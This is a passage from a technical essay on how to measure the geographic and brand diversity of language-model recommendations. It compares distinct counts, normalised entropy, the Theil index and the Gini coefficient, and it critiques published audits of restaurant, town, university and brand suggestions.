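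Their simulations also suggest a way to detect such errors. In clean data, the number of species seen once eventually falls as the sample grows, because rare species turn up again, but with a 10% error rate it kept rising. An auditor can plot *f*₁ against the number of mentions, and should suspect the matching if the line is still rising in a very large sample of country mentions. Even a 1% error rate would ruin the count. If model A produced 10,000 mentions and 1% of them were invented names, all different, its table would have about 105 rows instead of five.

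Counting different names for one place separately also inflates the number of distinct places. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports that when near-paraphrases count as separate items, the estimated chance of seeing a new item stays close to 1 however many answers are collected. A table with separate rows for Kiev and Kyiv has a mild form of this problem.

Deleting every place seen only once doesn't solve the problem. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* points out that some DNA software deletes sequences seen once and some doesn't, which makes the results hard to compare. In the example, deletion would leave *S* = 15 and *f*₁ = 0. Coverage would then be 1 and Chao1 would be 15, so the table would look complete even though half its countries had been deleted.

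Żatuchin's first extraction program had a filter of this kind, which dropped most one-word names that occurred only once, including GoHighLevel, a real software company. When a language model reviewed all the candidate names without the filter, Mistral's median count rose from 31 to 40.5. Checking fifteen rows in a table of countries by hand takes a few minutes, so there is little excuse for keeping or deleting them without looking.

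### The count as a fraction of a known list

If the auditor has a complete list of the places a model could name, they don't need to estimate the total. They can instead report *S*/*K*, the distinct count divided by the length of the list, which is the fraction of listed places that appear in the sample.

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for restaurant recommendations in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each prompt asked for ten restaurants and described a user by age, income, sex and whether they were a local or a visitor, which made 320 profiles per neighbourhood. The researchers matched the names to a database of food venues within five kilometres of the neighbourhood's centre.

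On average, 94.2% of the venues in a neighbourhood's list appeared in none of a given model's outputs for the 320 profiles, so the average *S*/*K* was 5.8%.

Some of these omissions were unavoidable. With 320 responses of ten names, a model could mention at most 3,200 venues, so at least 36% of a 5,000-venue list would go unmentioned even without repeats. In the researchers' regression, the number of venues in the area was by far the strongest predictor of the share never mentioned. The five-kilometre circles also overlap in a dense city, so a model may have named a restaurant for one neighbourhood but not the next. Nobody would want a guide that recommended every restaurant equally often, so mentioning a low fraction of venues isn't in itself a sign of bias.

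In the second, more informative experiment, the researchers gave each model a list of 100 real venues picked at random from the area and told it to choose ten. Across the 320 profiles, 41.5% of the listed venues were never chosen. By the formula for the expected count, if the models had picked at random, each venue would have had a probability of 0.9³²⁰ of being left out, which is practically zero. Ignorance of the venues can't explain the omissions either, since the prompt named them. The models also left out many of the same venues. All five omitted 18.8% of them, compared with an expected 2.0% if their omissions had been unrelated.

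The 41.5% comes from running the models at temperature zero, once per profile, so only differences between the profiles could make the answers vary. A model whose answers didn't depend on the profile would have returned the same ten names 320 times and left out 90%. More varied requests, such as for vegan food or a birthday dinner, would probably have lowered the 41.5%. The drop from 94.2% to 41.5% doesn't measure how much seeing a list helped the models, because *K* shrank to 100 at the same time.

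Newer models named more venues in the open experiment, where they had no list:

| Model | Venues never mentioned | Venues mentioned (*S*/*K*) | Distinct names that matched no venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.7% | 2.3% | 35.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.1% | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 4.7% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.4% | 9.6% | 23.5% |

The fraction of places mentioned nearly quadrupled from the older OpenAI model to the newer one and doubled between the two Google models, which is a large change in breadth. Both newer models still left out more than 90% of places, as Chen and colleagues stress.

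Web search didn't reduce GPT-6 Luna's overall share of unmentioned venues, and the share was significantly higher with search in three of the five cities. Perhaps searches for different users keep leading to the same "best restaurants" pages, though the experiment didn't test this.

The last column of the table matters for anyone who counts names without checking them against a list of venues. Across all five models, 31.1% of the distinct names matched no venue, so counting every name would have given a total at least 45% too high. Chen and colleagues call these names hallucinations, but some may be real restaurants under another name. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) reports an audit of cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali. Of 2,452 mentions that at first had no match, 38% were variant names of venues on the list, and only one name, with ten mentions, was probably invented.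 All four systems in that audit could search the web, which makes invented names less likely.

The Bali audit also shows how much the fraction depends on the list. In 2,208 responses, the four systems together recommended 689 of the 4,776 venues that Pitenin collected from Google's listings, or 14%. Pitenin's company sells tools for improving a business's visibility to AI, so it has an interest in a low figure. But a broader list that included street stalls and hotel bars might have around 9,400 entries, which would lower the figure to 7%. Lists of countries vary less, but model B's 20 countries would still be 10% of Kerche and colleagues' list and under 8% of Horde-Vo and colleagues' longer one.

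## What does normalised entropy tell, and what should it be divided by?

Unlike the distinct count, Shannon entropy uses every share in the frequency table, so it falls when one country dominates. Auditors usually divide it by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. The two common choices of maximum rank models A and B in opposite orders.

### From shares to entropy

If a place has a share *p* of the mentions, the surprise of one mention of it is −ln *p*. The surprise is zero for a place that the model names every time, and it grows as the place becomes rarer. Entropy is the average surprise over all the mentions:

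*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

In model A, every country has a share of 0.20, so every mention has a surprise of −ln 0.20 = ln 5 = 1.609. The average surprise, which is the entropy, is therefore also 1.609. In general, *S* places with equal shares have an entropy of ln *S*, which is the maximum for *S* places.

In model B, a mention of the United States has a surprise of −ln 0.62 = 0.478, and a mention of any of the other nineteen countries has a surprise of −ln 0.02 = 3.912. Weighting these by their shares gives

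*H* = 0.62 × 0.478 + 0.38 × 3.912 = 0.296 + 1.487 = 1.783

So B has the higher entropy, even though one country accounts for most of its mentions. The nineteen rare countries contribute 83% of that entropy. Raw entropy rises with the number of countries mentioned as well as with how evenly the mentions are spread, and B's larger number of countries more than offsets its unevenness.

Raw entropy is hard to compare across audits because its value depends on the base of the logarithm and its maximum depends on the number of options. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* gives the example of a city with six equally likely kinds of weather, whose entropy is about 2.6 in base 2 but 1.79 with natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, a value of 1.8 is close to the maximum for seven continents (ln 7 = 1.95) but only about a third of the maximum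 for the 193 member states of the United Nations (ln 193 = 5.263). Dividing entropy by its maximum cancels out the base and gives a score that always ranges from 0 to 1.

### Two denominators

The auditor can divide the entropy by ln *S*, its maximum for the places the model named, or by ln *K*, its maximum for all the places the model could have named.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
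| Entropy, *H* | 1.609 | 1.783 | 1.609 |
| *H* / ln *S* | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| *H* / ln 193 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Dividing by ln *S* makes A perfectly even and puts B far behind, but dividing by ln 193 puts B slightly ahead. A paper that reports "normalised entropy" without giving the denominator could therefore support either ranking of these two models.

*H*/ln *S* measures only evenness, which is how close the named countries come to equal shares. Countries that the model never named do not affect the score, so a model that mentioned only France and Germany, 50 times each, would score 1.00.

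*H*/ln *K* treats the missing countries as countries with a share of zero, so a model has to be both broad and even to score well. This is clear if we write it as a product:

*H*/ln *K* = (*H*/ln *S*) × (ln *S*/ln *K*)

The first factor is evenness and the second is breadth on a logarithmic scale. For A the product is 1.00 × 0.31, and for B it is 0.60 × 0.57. If *K* is fixed, this version ranks models in the same order as raw entropy.

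The two versions can also move in opposite directions when a model changes. Suppose A's 101st mention is of Chad. Its entropy rises from 1.609 to 1.649, and *H*/ln 193 rises from 0.306 to 0.313. But *S* is now 6, so *H*/ln *S* drops from 1.00 to 0.92. The drop correctly reflects that A's shares are less even, but it would be absurd to read it as more bias when A has only named one more country. A single misread place name can also noticeably lower *H*/ln *S*.

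When a model names only one place, *H*/ln *S* is undefined, because *H* and ln 1 are both zero. This can easily happen with a prompt such as "Name one country", and it is the most extreme concentration possible. It is better to write "undefined" and report that *S* = 1 than to assign a score, because there are arguments for both 0 and 1. A model that names Canada 99 times and Japan once scores 0.08, and the score approaches 0 as Japan's share shrinks. But one country with all the mentions is also, trivially, an equal split among the named countries, which would suggest 1. *H*/ln *K* is still defined in this case and equals 0.

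Its weakness is that someone has to choose *K*. For countries the choice makes little difference, because the logarithm grows slowly. Replacing the 193 UN members with Horde-Vo and colleagues' list of 263 countries lowers A's score from 0.31 to 0.29 and B's from 0.34 to 0.32. But the list must include every place in the table. Taiwan and Kosovo are not UN members, so an auditor who finds them in the model's text needs a longer list or a rule for leaving them out.

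The choice matters much more for cities. A model that names 100 cities equally often scores 0.67 if the auditor's list has 1,000 cities, but 0.27 if the list has 25 million entries, about the size of GeoNames. City scores from two audits are comparable only if both audits used the same list.

Some audits have no official list to use. *GeoDiv* (2026) measures the diversity of generated images of everyday things, such as houses and cars, in 16 countries. It uses language models to choose which attributes of the objects and their backgrounds to examine, and reports exp(*H*) for each attribute. The highest possible value is the number of options listed for that attribute, so leaving out real options would make it easier for an image generator to come near the maximum.

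I would pair the distinct count with *H*/ln *S*, because *H*/ln *K* includes breadth a second time.

### When there are few answers

Neither ln *S* nor ln *K* is the right maximum when a sample is too small to reach it. Thirty mentions can cover at most 30 of 193 countries, so even if every mention were of a different country, the score would be only ln 30/ln 193 = 0.65.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, worked out the maximum for any number of answers. They tested whether a model's output is more varied when it is asked the same question in English, Chinese and Japanese and the three answers are joined together. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models, all now old.

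Let *k* be the number of answers and *m* the number of categories. Entropy is highest when the answers are spread as evenly as possible. Dividing *k* by *m* gives a whole number *q* and a remainder *r*, so in the most even split *r* categories get *q* + 1 answers each and the other *m* − *r* get *q* each. The maximum is therefore

*H*max(*k*, *m*) = −*r* × (*q* + 1)/*k* × ln((*q* + 1)/*k*) − (*m* − *r*) × *q*/*k* × ln(*q*/*k*)

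where a category with no answers adds nothing. With five answers and four options, the best split is 2, 1, 1, 1, and the maximum is 1.332 instead of ln 4 = 1.386. With fewer answers than categories, the formula reduces to ln *k*.

The correction changes what the scores mean. In one task, the models agreed or disagreed with statements about controversial social norms, and each method produced three answers per statement. Three answers to a two-way question can only split 3–0, which scores 0, or 2–1, which is the most even split possible and scores 1. The average score is therefore the proportion of statements on which the three answers were not unanimous. GPT-4o scored 0.076 with three English prompts and 0.247 with the best multilingual version, so its answers differed on about 8% of statements with the English prompts and about 25% with the multilingual version. If Wang and colleagues had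 divided by ln 2, each 2–1 split would have scored 0.92, and the average would no longer equal that proportion.

The other task is closer to an audit of places. The models answered each of 105 requests, such as "Name some writers that inspire you", three times with ten names per answer, giving 30 names per request. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each person's nationality, ethnicity and region. The maximum entropy was ln 30 for nationality and ethnicity. For the eight regions, the most even split of 30 names gives an entropy of 2.072, almost the same as ln 8.

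Averaged over the three attributes, GPT-4o scored 0.315 with English prompts and 0.415 with the basic multilingual version. A set of ten Americans, ten Chinese people and ten Japanese people would score 0.32 for nationality and 0.31 for region, close to the English average. The multilingual lists must have been more mixed than this set. Still, some of the gain probably comes from combining lists that lean towards different countries, and that part of the gain wouldn't benefit a user who asks in only one language.

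The formula also applies to models A and B, since 100 mentions can't cover 193 countries. Dividing by ln 100 raises A's score to 0.35 and B's to 0.39. With 1,000 mentions, the exact maximum is 5.260, so the auditor can safely use ln 193 = 5.263.

### Lists that can't repeat a country

Lists of ten different countries have the opposite problem, because their minimum score is well above zero. No country's share of mentions can exceed 0.10, so every mention has a surprise of at least −ln 0.1 = 2.303. *H* is the average surprise, so it is also at least 2.303, and the score over 193 countries is at least 2.303/5.263 = 0.44.

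A model that returned the same ten countries every time would get this score. It would score higher than model B, which got 0.34 despite naming twice as many countries. If the entropy were divided by ln *S* instead, the same ten-country lists would score 1.00, the maximum.

The minimum depends on the length of the list. It is 0.31 for lists of five and 0.57 for lists of twenty, so two audits with different list lengths aren't comparable. One repair is to measure from the minimum instead of from zero:

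(*H* − ln 10)/(ln 193 − ln 10)

This gives 0 when a model lists the same ten countries every time and 1 when all 193 countries have equal shares. However, a model that always puts Canada first and rotates evenly through the other 192 countries scores 0.93, against 0.96 on the ordinary scale. Entropy calculated only from the first country in each list would be 0.

Wang and colleagues' lists of ten people don't have this minimum. The ten names are different, but all ten people can be American.

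### Cities within countries

Suppose a model names ten French cities equally often. The distribution over cities is perfectly even, with *H* = ln 10 = 2.303 and *H*/ln *S* = 1.00, but the distribution over countries has an entropy of zero because France is the only entry.

The chain rule for entropy connects the two tables:

*H*(cities) = *H*(countries) + Σ *p*(country) × *H*(cities within that country)

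The second term is the average entropy within countries, weighted by each country's share of mentions. For the French cities, the first term is 0 and the second is 2.303. For ten cities in ten countries, the first term is 2.303 and the second is 0. Both models get the same city-level score, but reporting the two terms separately distinguishes them.

Most real tables fall in between. If half of a model's mentions are of Tokyo and the rest are split equally among five French cities, the entropy between countries is ln 2 = 0.693. The entropy is 0 within Japan and ln 5 = 1.609 within France. These average to 0.805, so the total is 1.498. Calculating entropy directly from the six city shares gives the same total.

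The rule works at any level. Model C's five countries have an entropy of 1.609. Grouped by continent, its mentions split into 40 for North America, 40 for Europe and 20 for Asia, with an entropy of 1.055. The remaining 0.555 is variety within continents. Model A has the same split, so grouping by continent doesn't separate A from C.

The chain rule applies only to raw entropy, because each normalised score has a different denominator. Merging places can never raise *H*, but it can raise *H*/ln *S*. For example, sorting B's mentions into "United States" and "rest of the world" gives a 62 to 38 split and raises B's evenness from 0.60 to 0.96.

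Another approach is to keep one table and give less credit for places that resemble each other. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* does this for landmarks in Vienna. It measures similarity by the number of links between two landmarks in Wikidata, a public database of connected facts. St. Stephen's Cathedral is three links from the Karlskirche, another church, and four from the State Opera, so the similarities are 1/3 and 1/4. The idea is sensible, but it rates an opera house as only slightly less similar to the cathedral than another church is, and the scores depend on how volunteers have organised the database. For cities, the chain rule is simpler and needs only the country of each city.

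### Entropy in small samples

Entropy measured on a small sample is usually too low. If a model is equally likely to mention each of five countries, a sample of ten mentions is perfectly even only when each country comes up exactly twice, which happens in about 1% of samples. All other samples have lower entropy than the model. Small samples also miss rare places, which lowers the entropy further.

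The psychologist George Miller and the statistician William Madow worked out the approximate size of this error in the 1950s. Their correction adds

(*S* − 1)/(2*n*)

to the sample entropy. For 100 mentions this is 4/200 = 0.02 for five countries and 19/200 = 0.095 for twenty, so the uncorrected figure puts broader models at a disadvantage.

The table below shows the average entropy of random samples before and after the correction, using the shares of A and B as their true probabilities.

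| Mentions | A, sample | A, corrected | B, sample | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.76 |
| True value | 1.61 | | 1.78 | |

With 25 mentions, A appears to have higher entropy than B, although B's true entropy is higher. The correction narrows the gap but doesn't restore the right order. It uses the observed *S*, and 25 mentions from B contain only 8.5 of its 20 countries on average. With 100 mentions, the order is right even without the correction.

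A small sample lowers the denominator of *H*/ln *S* as well as the entropy, so the ratio can come out too high. For model B with 25 mentions, the average entropy divided by ln 8.5 is about 0.65, above the true 0.60. The correction can also push a score above its maximum. If model A's invented table were a real sample, its corrected entropy would be 1.629, which is more than ln 5 (1.609).

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, every method produced 30 names per request, so all the scores were too low by similar amounts. The shortfall was probably slightly larger for the more varied methods, so the true differences may be a little larger than the published ones. The correction assumes that mentions are independent, as does the formula for the expected distinct count, and it doesn't replace a confidence interval.

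### An audit of American towns

*Unequal Opportunities* (Dudy et al., 2025) examined which American cities and towns language models recommend to people who want to move, travel or start a business. It tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Some prompts were real questions from Reddit, such as one from a family looking for a small, cheap town near water in Michigan. Others were generic versions, such as "I'm visiting Alabama, can you please recommend me cities or towns to visit?" A third set added a single constraint.

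They measured how much the answers overlapped, how unequally the recommendations were distributed, and whether the recommended places differed in characteristics such as income, rent, poverty and racial composition. They found consistent demographic biases and warned that these could produce a "rich-get-richer" effect. The warning is plausible, but the study did not examine whether people or businesses follow the recommendations.

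The twelve generic prompts each name a different state. If an auditor pooled the answers, with equal numbers of recommendations for each state, the chain rule would guarantee an entropy of at least ln 12 = 2.485, even if the model recommended only one town per state. That minimum would come entirely from the prompts, so the auditor should calculate entropy separately for each prompt.

*Supplementary material for Unequal Opportunities* (2025) defines three measures of inequality: entropy, the Theil index and the share of recommendations that go to the five most frequent places. It argues that the Theil index addresses a problem with entropy, which may be higher for a model that always recommends the same five places than for one that recommends different places each time.

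Raw entropy can distinguish a model that repeats the same towns from one that names new towns in each answer. Suppose each model gives 20 answers with five towns each. The repetitive model names the same five towns 20 times each, so its entropy is ln 5 = 1.61. The varied model names 100 towns once each, which gives ln 100 = 4.61. If answers are of equal length and no two share a town, the chain rule implies that the entropy is at least the logarithm of the number of answers. With five or more answers, the varied model's entropy is therefore at least ln 5, the repetitive model's value.

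The warning does apply to *H*/ln *S*, which gives both models 1.00. *H*/ln *S* can even give the repetitive model a higher score than a more varied one, such as a third model that recommends one fixed town and four new ones in every answer.

| | Same five towns | One fixed town, four new | Five new towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct count, *S* | 5 | 81 | 100 |
| Entropy, *H* | 1.61 | 4.01 | 4.61 |
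| *H*/ln *S* | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Theil index | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Share of the top five | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The Theil index makes the same mistake. Economists use it to measure income inequality, and 0 means perfect equality. Write *f*ᵢ for the number of times the model recommends town *i*, and μ for the average, *n*/*S*. The index is

*T* = (1/*S*) Σ (*f*ᵢ/μ) ln(*f*ᵢ/μ)

Since *f*ᵢ/μ is the same as *S* × *p*ᵢ, the *S* cancels with the 1/*S* in front:

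*T* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*S* × *p*ᵢ) = ln *S* + Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ = ln *S* − *H*

So the Theil index *T* is the difference between the entropy *H* and its maximum for the places named, ln *S*, and can be calculated from *S* and *H* alone. The factor 1/*S* cancels, although the supplement says it accounts for the number of unique recommendations. *T* is 0 for model A and 1.21 for model B. Like *H*/ln *S*, it makes A look perfect because it compares the entropy only with the maximum for the places named.

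The supplement's third measure, the top-five share, separates the repetitive model from the varied one (1.00 against 0.05), but it ignores how the mentions are divided among the top five places. A model that named the United States 96 times and four other countries once each would have a top-five share of 1.00, the same as Model A.

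## What do the two measures show together that neither shows alone?

The distinct count *S* and the normalised entropy *H*/ln *S*, which ecologists call *J*, can each be high or low. That gives four combinations, shown here with 100 country mentions each:

| | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Few countries | Model A: five countries 20 times each (*S* = 5, *J* = 1.00) | United States 96 times, four others once each (*S* = 5, *J* = 0.14) |
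| Many countries | Twenty countries 5 times each (*S* = 20, *J* = 1.00) | Model B: United States 62 times, nineteen others twice each (*S* = 20, *J* = 0.60) |

Someone who keeps asking model A for a country gets the same five names, each equally often. *J* alone would be misleading here, because its value of 1.00 looks like a perfect result.

Model B names 20 countries, but one of them takes most of the mentions and the others appear only occasionally. *S* alone would mislead a reader, because it counts the countries without showing how often each is named.

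The top right cell shows a model that gives nearly the same answer every time, as with the generated images of Vienna, almost all of which showed the same cathedral. Both figures are low, but judged by *S* alone, this model would tie with A. In the bottom left cell, both figures are high and describe the spread accurately, although the twenty countries could still all be European.

The grid has no natural cutoff between few and many countries, or between even and uneven distributions. Twenty countries is a lot for suggestions for weekend trips, but only about a tenth of the world's total. The grid is therefore more useful for comparing models on the same prompts than for grading one model.

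### One entropy, many pairs

Since *J* is *H*/ln *S*, multiplying by ln *S* gives back the entropy:

*H* = *J* × ln *S*

Model A's entropy is 1.00 × 1.609 = 1.609, and model B's is 0.595 × 2.996 = 1.783. B's ln *S* is 86% larger than A's, but its *J* is 40% smaller. These differences nearly cancel, so B's entropy is only 11% higher, and a reader who saw only the entropies would think the models were much alike.

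Many other pairs of country count and *J* give the same entropy as B, including six countries with a *J* of 0.995, ten with 0.77, fifty with 0.46 and all 193 UN members with 0.34. Kvålseth (2024), in *Diversity analysis*, plots such combinations as a curve, using a corrected evenness index in place of *J*. The curve is steepest at the left, where a large drop in evenness must offset a few extra species.

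This is a practical problem for audits that publish only the entropy. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested how well models could identify where in South Korea an image came from, and found that they often mistook mid-sized cities for Seoul. It compared how concentrated the models' guesses were by ranking them on raw entropy over the predicted cities, from 5.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 1.91 for Qwen2-VL-72B, and attributed the low value to extreme concentration on a few urban centres.

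That may well be right, but the entropy doesn't establish it. A model that guesses seven cities equally often has an entropy of about 1.9, using natural logarithms. So does a model that guesses Seoul 71% of the time and splits the rest equally among 99 other cities. The first model would never guess a small town, while the second would guess many of them. Publishing *S* next to the entropy would distinguish the two cases.

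An auditor who publishes *S* and *J* loses nothing by leaving out the entropy, because readers can multiply to get it.

### Complementary but not independent

Together, *S* and *J* determine the entropy, but neither can be calculated from the other. Kvålseth generated 30 random distributions with between 2 and 100 species and found a correlation of −0.01 between the number of species and *J*. With 30 distributions, a correlation would have to reach about 0.36 in either direction to be statistically significant, so this result rules out a strong link but not a modest one. Field data don't show a consistent link either. Kvålseth cites a meta-analysis of 229 datasets in which the correlation was significant in 71. It was positive in 140 and negative in the other 89.

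Some ecologists wanted evenness indices to be independent of species richness, which is a stricter requirement than low correlation. Smith and Wilson made this their most important criterion in *A consumer's guide to evenness indices* (1996). Jost replied in *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity* (2010) that diversity mathematically cannot be split into independent richness and evenness components.

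Jost's claim is compatible with a correlation of zero, because the dependence Jost describes follows from the arithmetic, while a correlation describes only the distributions that were collected or generated.

A new rare place raises *S* and usually lowers *J*, as one mention of Chad does for model A. But if model B's 101st mention is of a new country, *S* rises to 21 and *J* also rises, from 0.595 to 0.598, because the new country is not much rarer than B's nineteen other rarely mentioned countries and slightly reduces the United States' share. If B had 1,000 mentions in the same proportions, one mention of a new country would lower *J* to 0.588. In a large sample, the countries still missing are mostly very rare, so finding one usually lowers *J*.

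The number of mentions also limits which pairs of values are possible. The least even way to spread 100 mentions over *S* countries is to mention every country once except one, which gets all the rest.

| Countries in 100 mentions | Lowest possible *J* |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1.00 |

A *J* of 0.70 is therefore fairly uneven for five countries, and close to the worst possible for fifty.

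Even without this limit, the same kind of unevenness gives a higher *J* in a broader table. *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity* includes a comparison in which *J* rises from 0.50 with 4 species to 0.75 with 16 and 0.89 with 512. One way to get these values is for half the species to share almost all the individuals equally while the other half have almost none. An alternative measure, built from Hill numbers, stays at 0.5 throughout. Jost treats *J* as a measure of relative evenness, which compares a distribution with the most and least even ones possible for the same number of species. Comparisons of *J* between two models are safest when their distinct counts are similar.

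Alroy (2025), in *Does Evenness Even Exist?*, would prefer ecologists to fit theoretical distributions to their data rather than rely on evenness indices. Alroy objects that the indices are overly sensitive to the dominant species and replicate poorly within the same community. The first objection matters less in a bias audit, because the auditor is looking for dominant countries. If the United States' share in model B rose from 0.62 to 0.72, *J* would fall from 0.60 to 0.47, as it should when one country becomes more dominant. Poor replication would still be a problem, but an auditor can check for it by calculating *J* separately for several batches of answers.

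### An audit of university advice

Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, audited a model that belongs in the same cell as B. They wrote 360 student profiles, one for each combination of 40 nationalities, three genders and three economic classes. For each profile they asked for three universities where the student had a good chance of admission to a master's programme, and repeated every prompt ten times. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which are all small and now old.

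The audit covers more than 25,000 recommendations. Llama named the most places, with 481 universities in 58 countries according to the abstract, though the table for the basic prompt lists 61 countries. Mistral named universities in 27 countries and Gemma in 22. Yet between 52% and 80% of the recommendations, depending on the model, were for universities in the United States and the United Kingdom.

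A count of 58 countries can make a model's recommendations look more evenly spread than they are. If two of 61 countries receive at least 52% of the recommendations, *J* can be at most 0.73. It reaches that value only if those two countries have equal shares and the other 59 also have equal shares, so Llama's actual *J* is almost certainly lower.

Llama's higher count of distinct countries may be partly due to sample size, since its table has 13,176 entries and Gemma's has 6,900. The effect is probably small, because a model adds few new countries after its first several thousand recommendations.

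Shailya and colleagues also tried adding a request for universities regionally accessible to the student. Gemma's count rose from 22 countries to 37 and Mistral's from 27 to 43, while Llama's went from 61 to 60. By *S* alone, the request worked well for Gemma and Mistral, but prestigious Western universities remained among the most frequent suggestions from all three models. Reporting *J* for each prompt would show how much of the improvement came from a real shift in the recommendations and how much from a few new countries named once or twice.

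### A single geographic score

Instead of a pair of measures, Shailya and colleagues built a score for each country that combines how many of its universities a model recommends with how good those universities are. They used a catalogue of 1,503 ranked universities. The first part of the score starts from two fractions:

representation = the country's universities recommended at least once / its universities in the catalogue

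availability = the country's universities in the catalogue / 1,503

To stop countries with large university systems from dominating the score, the researchers divide representation by availability and cap the result at 1.

If a model recommends one university, once, from a country with 15 in the catalogue, representation is 1/15 = 0.067 and availability is 15/1,503 = 0.010. The ratio is 6.7, which exceeds the cap, so the country gets the maximum. One recommendation is enough for any country with 38 or fewer universities in the catalogue. The United States has 197 and needs 26 different recommended universities to reach the maximum.

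Gemma's results show the consequence. The university counts below follow from the proportions that the researchers published.

| Country | Universities in catalogue | Recommended at least once | First part | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 11 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Canada | 30 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| United Kingdom | 90 | 22 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| United States | 197 | 21 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

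Shailya and colleagues interpret a value below 1 in the first part as under-representation. On that reading, Gemma under-represents the United States, even though the audit's main finding is that the United States and the United Kingdom get most of the recommendations.

This happens partly because the formula corrects for size twice. Representation is already a fraction of each country's own universities, so if a model picked universities at random from the catalogue, the expected fraction would be the same for every country. Dividing by availability then lowers the scores of large countries because of their size alone.

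The formula also doesn't measure how often a model recommends each country. The first part counts a university once whether the model suggests it once or 3,000 times. The second part, called reputational coverage, uses the number of recommendations only to weight universities within the same country. If Gemma had recommended every American university a hundred times as often, the American score would not have changed, so the score can't show the concentration on two countries.

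Reputational coverage is an average of the recommended universities' ranks, rescaled so that the country's best-ranked university gets 1 and its worst gets 0. The final score is the square root of the product of the two parts, so the score is zero if either part is zero.

That creates a different problem for India, which has 46 universities in the catalogue. Llama recommended one of them, which gives 0.71 for the first part, but reputational coverage and the final score were both zero. Gemma and Mistral recommended none and also scored zero. Shailya and colleagues describe India as completely invisible to all three models, but this is true only of Gemma and Mistral.

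Nigeria has two universities in the catalogue, and Llama recommended both, but the final score was only 0.29 because reputational coverage was 0.08. With only two universities, the higher-ranked one gets 1 and the other gets 0, however close their ranks are. The 0.08 therefore means that about 8% of Llama's Nigerian recommendations went to the higher-ranked university, and doesn't measure how much better that university is.

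Readers can trace all of this because Shailya and colleagues published the components of the final score alongside it. For their main finding, though, the number of countries and the evenness across countries would have been simpler and more informative than the score.

### Fewer brands, spread more evenly

Audits of brand recommendations also need two figures. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) sets out a protocol for asking a model the same question many times and measuring how its brand recommendations vary. It cites a companion study in which prompts about gifts for women produced fewer brands than prompts about gifts for men, but the recommendations were spread more evenly across those brands. Żatuchin points out that an auditor who reported only the number of brands would call the model severely biased, while one who reported only their distribution would call it roughly fair.

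The second effect in that finding is very small. The protocol gives 0.464 for volume and 1.010 for distribution. If these are ratios of the women's prompts to the men's, as they appear to be, the women's prompts produced less than half as many brands, spread 1% more evenly. The finding would be better described as "fewer brands, about equally spread".

The shortage of brands for women also depends on the occasion. *Gender Bias in Large Language Model Brand Recommendations*, which supplied the data, found 28% to 61% fewer brands for women in Christmas prompts but slightly more in Gemini's answers about Valentine's Day. After correcting the protocol in October 2026, Żatuchin could not distinguish the Valentine's Day difference from zero.

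### Gini and entropy

The protocol makes a second claim about complementary measures, and this one is doubtful. It concerns entropy and the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For *S* places with shares *p*ᵢ, the Gini coefficient is

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ| / (2*S*)

The Gini coefficient adds up the differences in share between all pairs of places and divides the total by twice the number of places. It is 0 when every share is equal, as in model A. In model B, the United States' share differs from that of each of the other nineteen countries by 0.60, and the sum counts each pair twice, so *G* = 2 × 19 × 0.60/40 = 0.57.

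Żatuchin calculated entropy and Gini for 15 combinations of prompt and model, with ten answers each, and found a correlation of −0.99 between the two measures. Żatuchin treats this as confirmation that they are complementary in one part of the paper, and as a reason to leave out entropy when the auditor already reports Gini in another.

The second reading is right, because with a correlation that close to −1, a reader who knows one measure can predict the other almost exactly and learns very little from seeing both. Complementary measures have a correlation near zero, such as Kvålseth's −0.01 between species richness and *J*.

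The −0.99 is also weak evidence about brands. Ten of the 15 combinations come from GPT and Grok, and the program that searched their answers for brand names found mostly fragments of ordinary words. Of the 117 matches, 89 were inside longer words, and 100 were "away" or "ember". The measures also appear to describe how the number of brands varied across the ten answers, not how the mentions were divided among brands. In that case the correlation only shows that two summaries of the same ten numbers agree.

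Even a genuine correlation of this size would not make two measures interchangeable. In Kvålseth's random distributions, *J* and an evenness index based on the Simpson index had a correlation of 0.99, yet for one distribution of 30 species *J* was 0.39 and the other index was 0.52.

Gini and *J* can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a fourth model names five countries 17 times each and fifteen others once each.

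| | Distinct count | Largest share | *J* | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 20 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Fourth model | 20 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The fourth model is more even than B by *J* but less even by Gini. It has 75 pairs of countries with a large gap between them, while B has 19, but B's gaps are much wider. *J* is the better measure here for an auditor worried about a single default country, because B gives the United States 62% of its mentions, while the fourth model gives no country more than 17%.

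Gini can be worth reporting alongside *J* when the shape of the distribution matters. It cannot replace the distinct count, because neither Gini nor *J* includes the countries that a model never names.

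## Can one effective number of places replace the pair?

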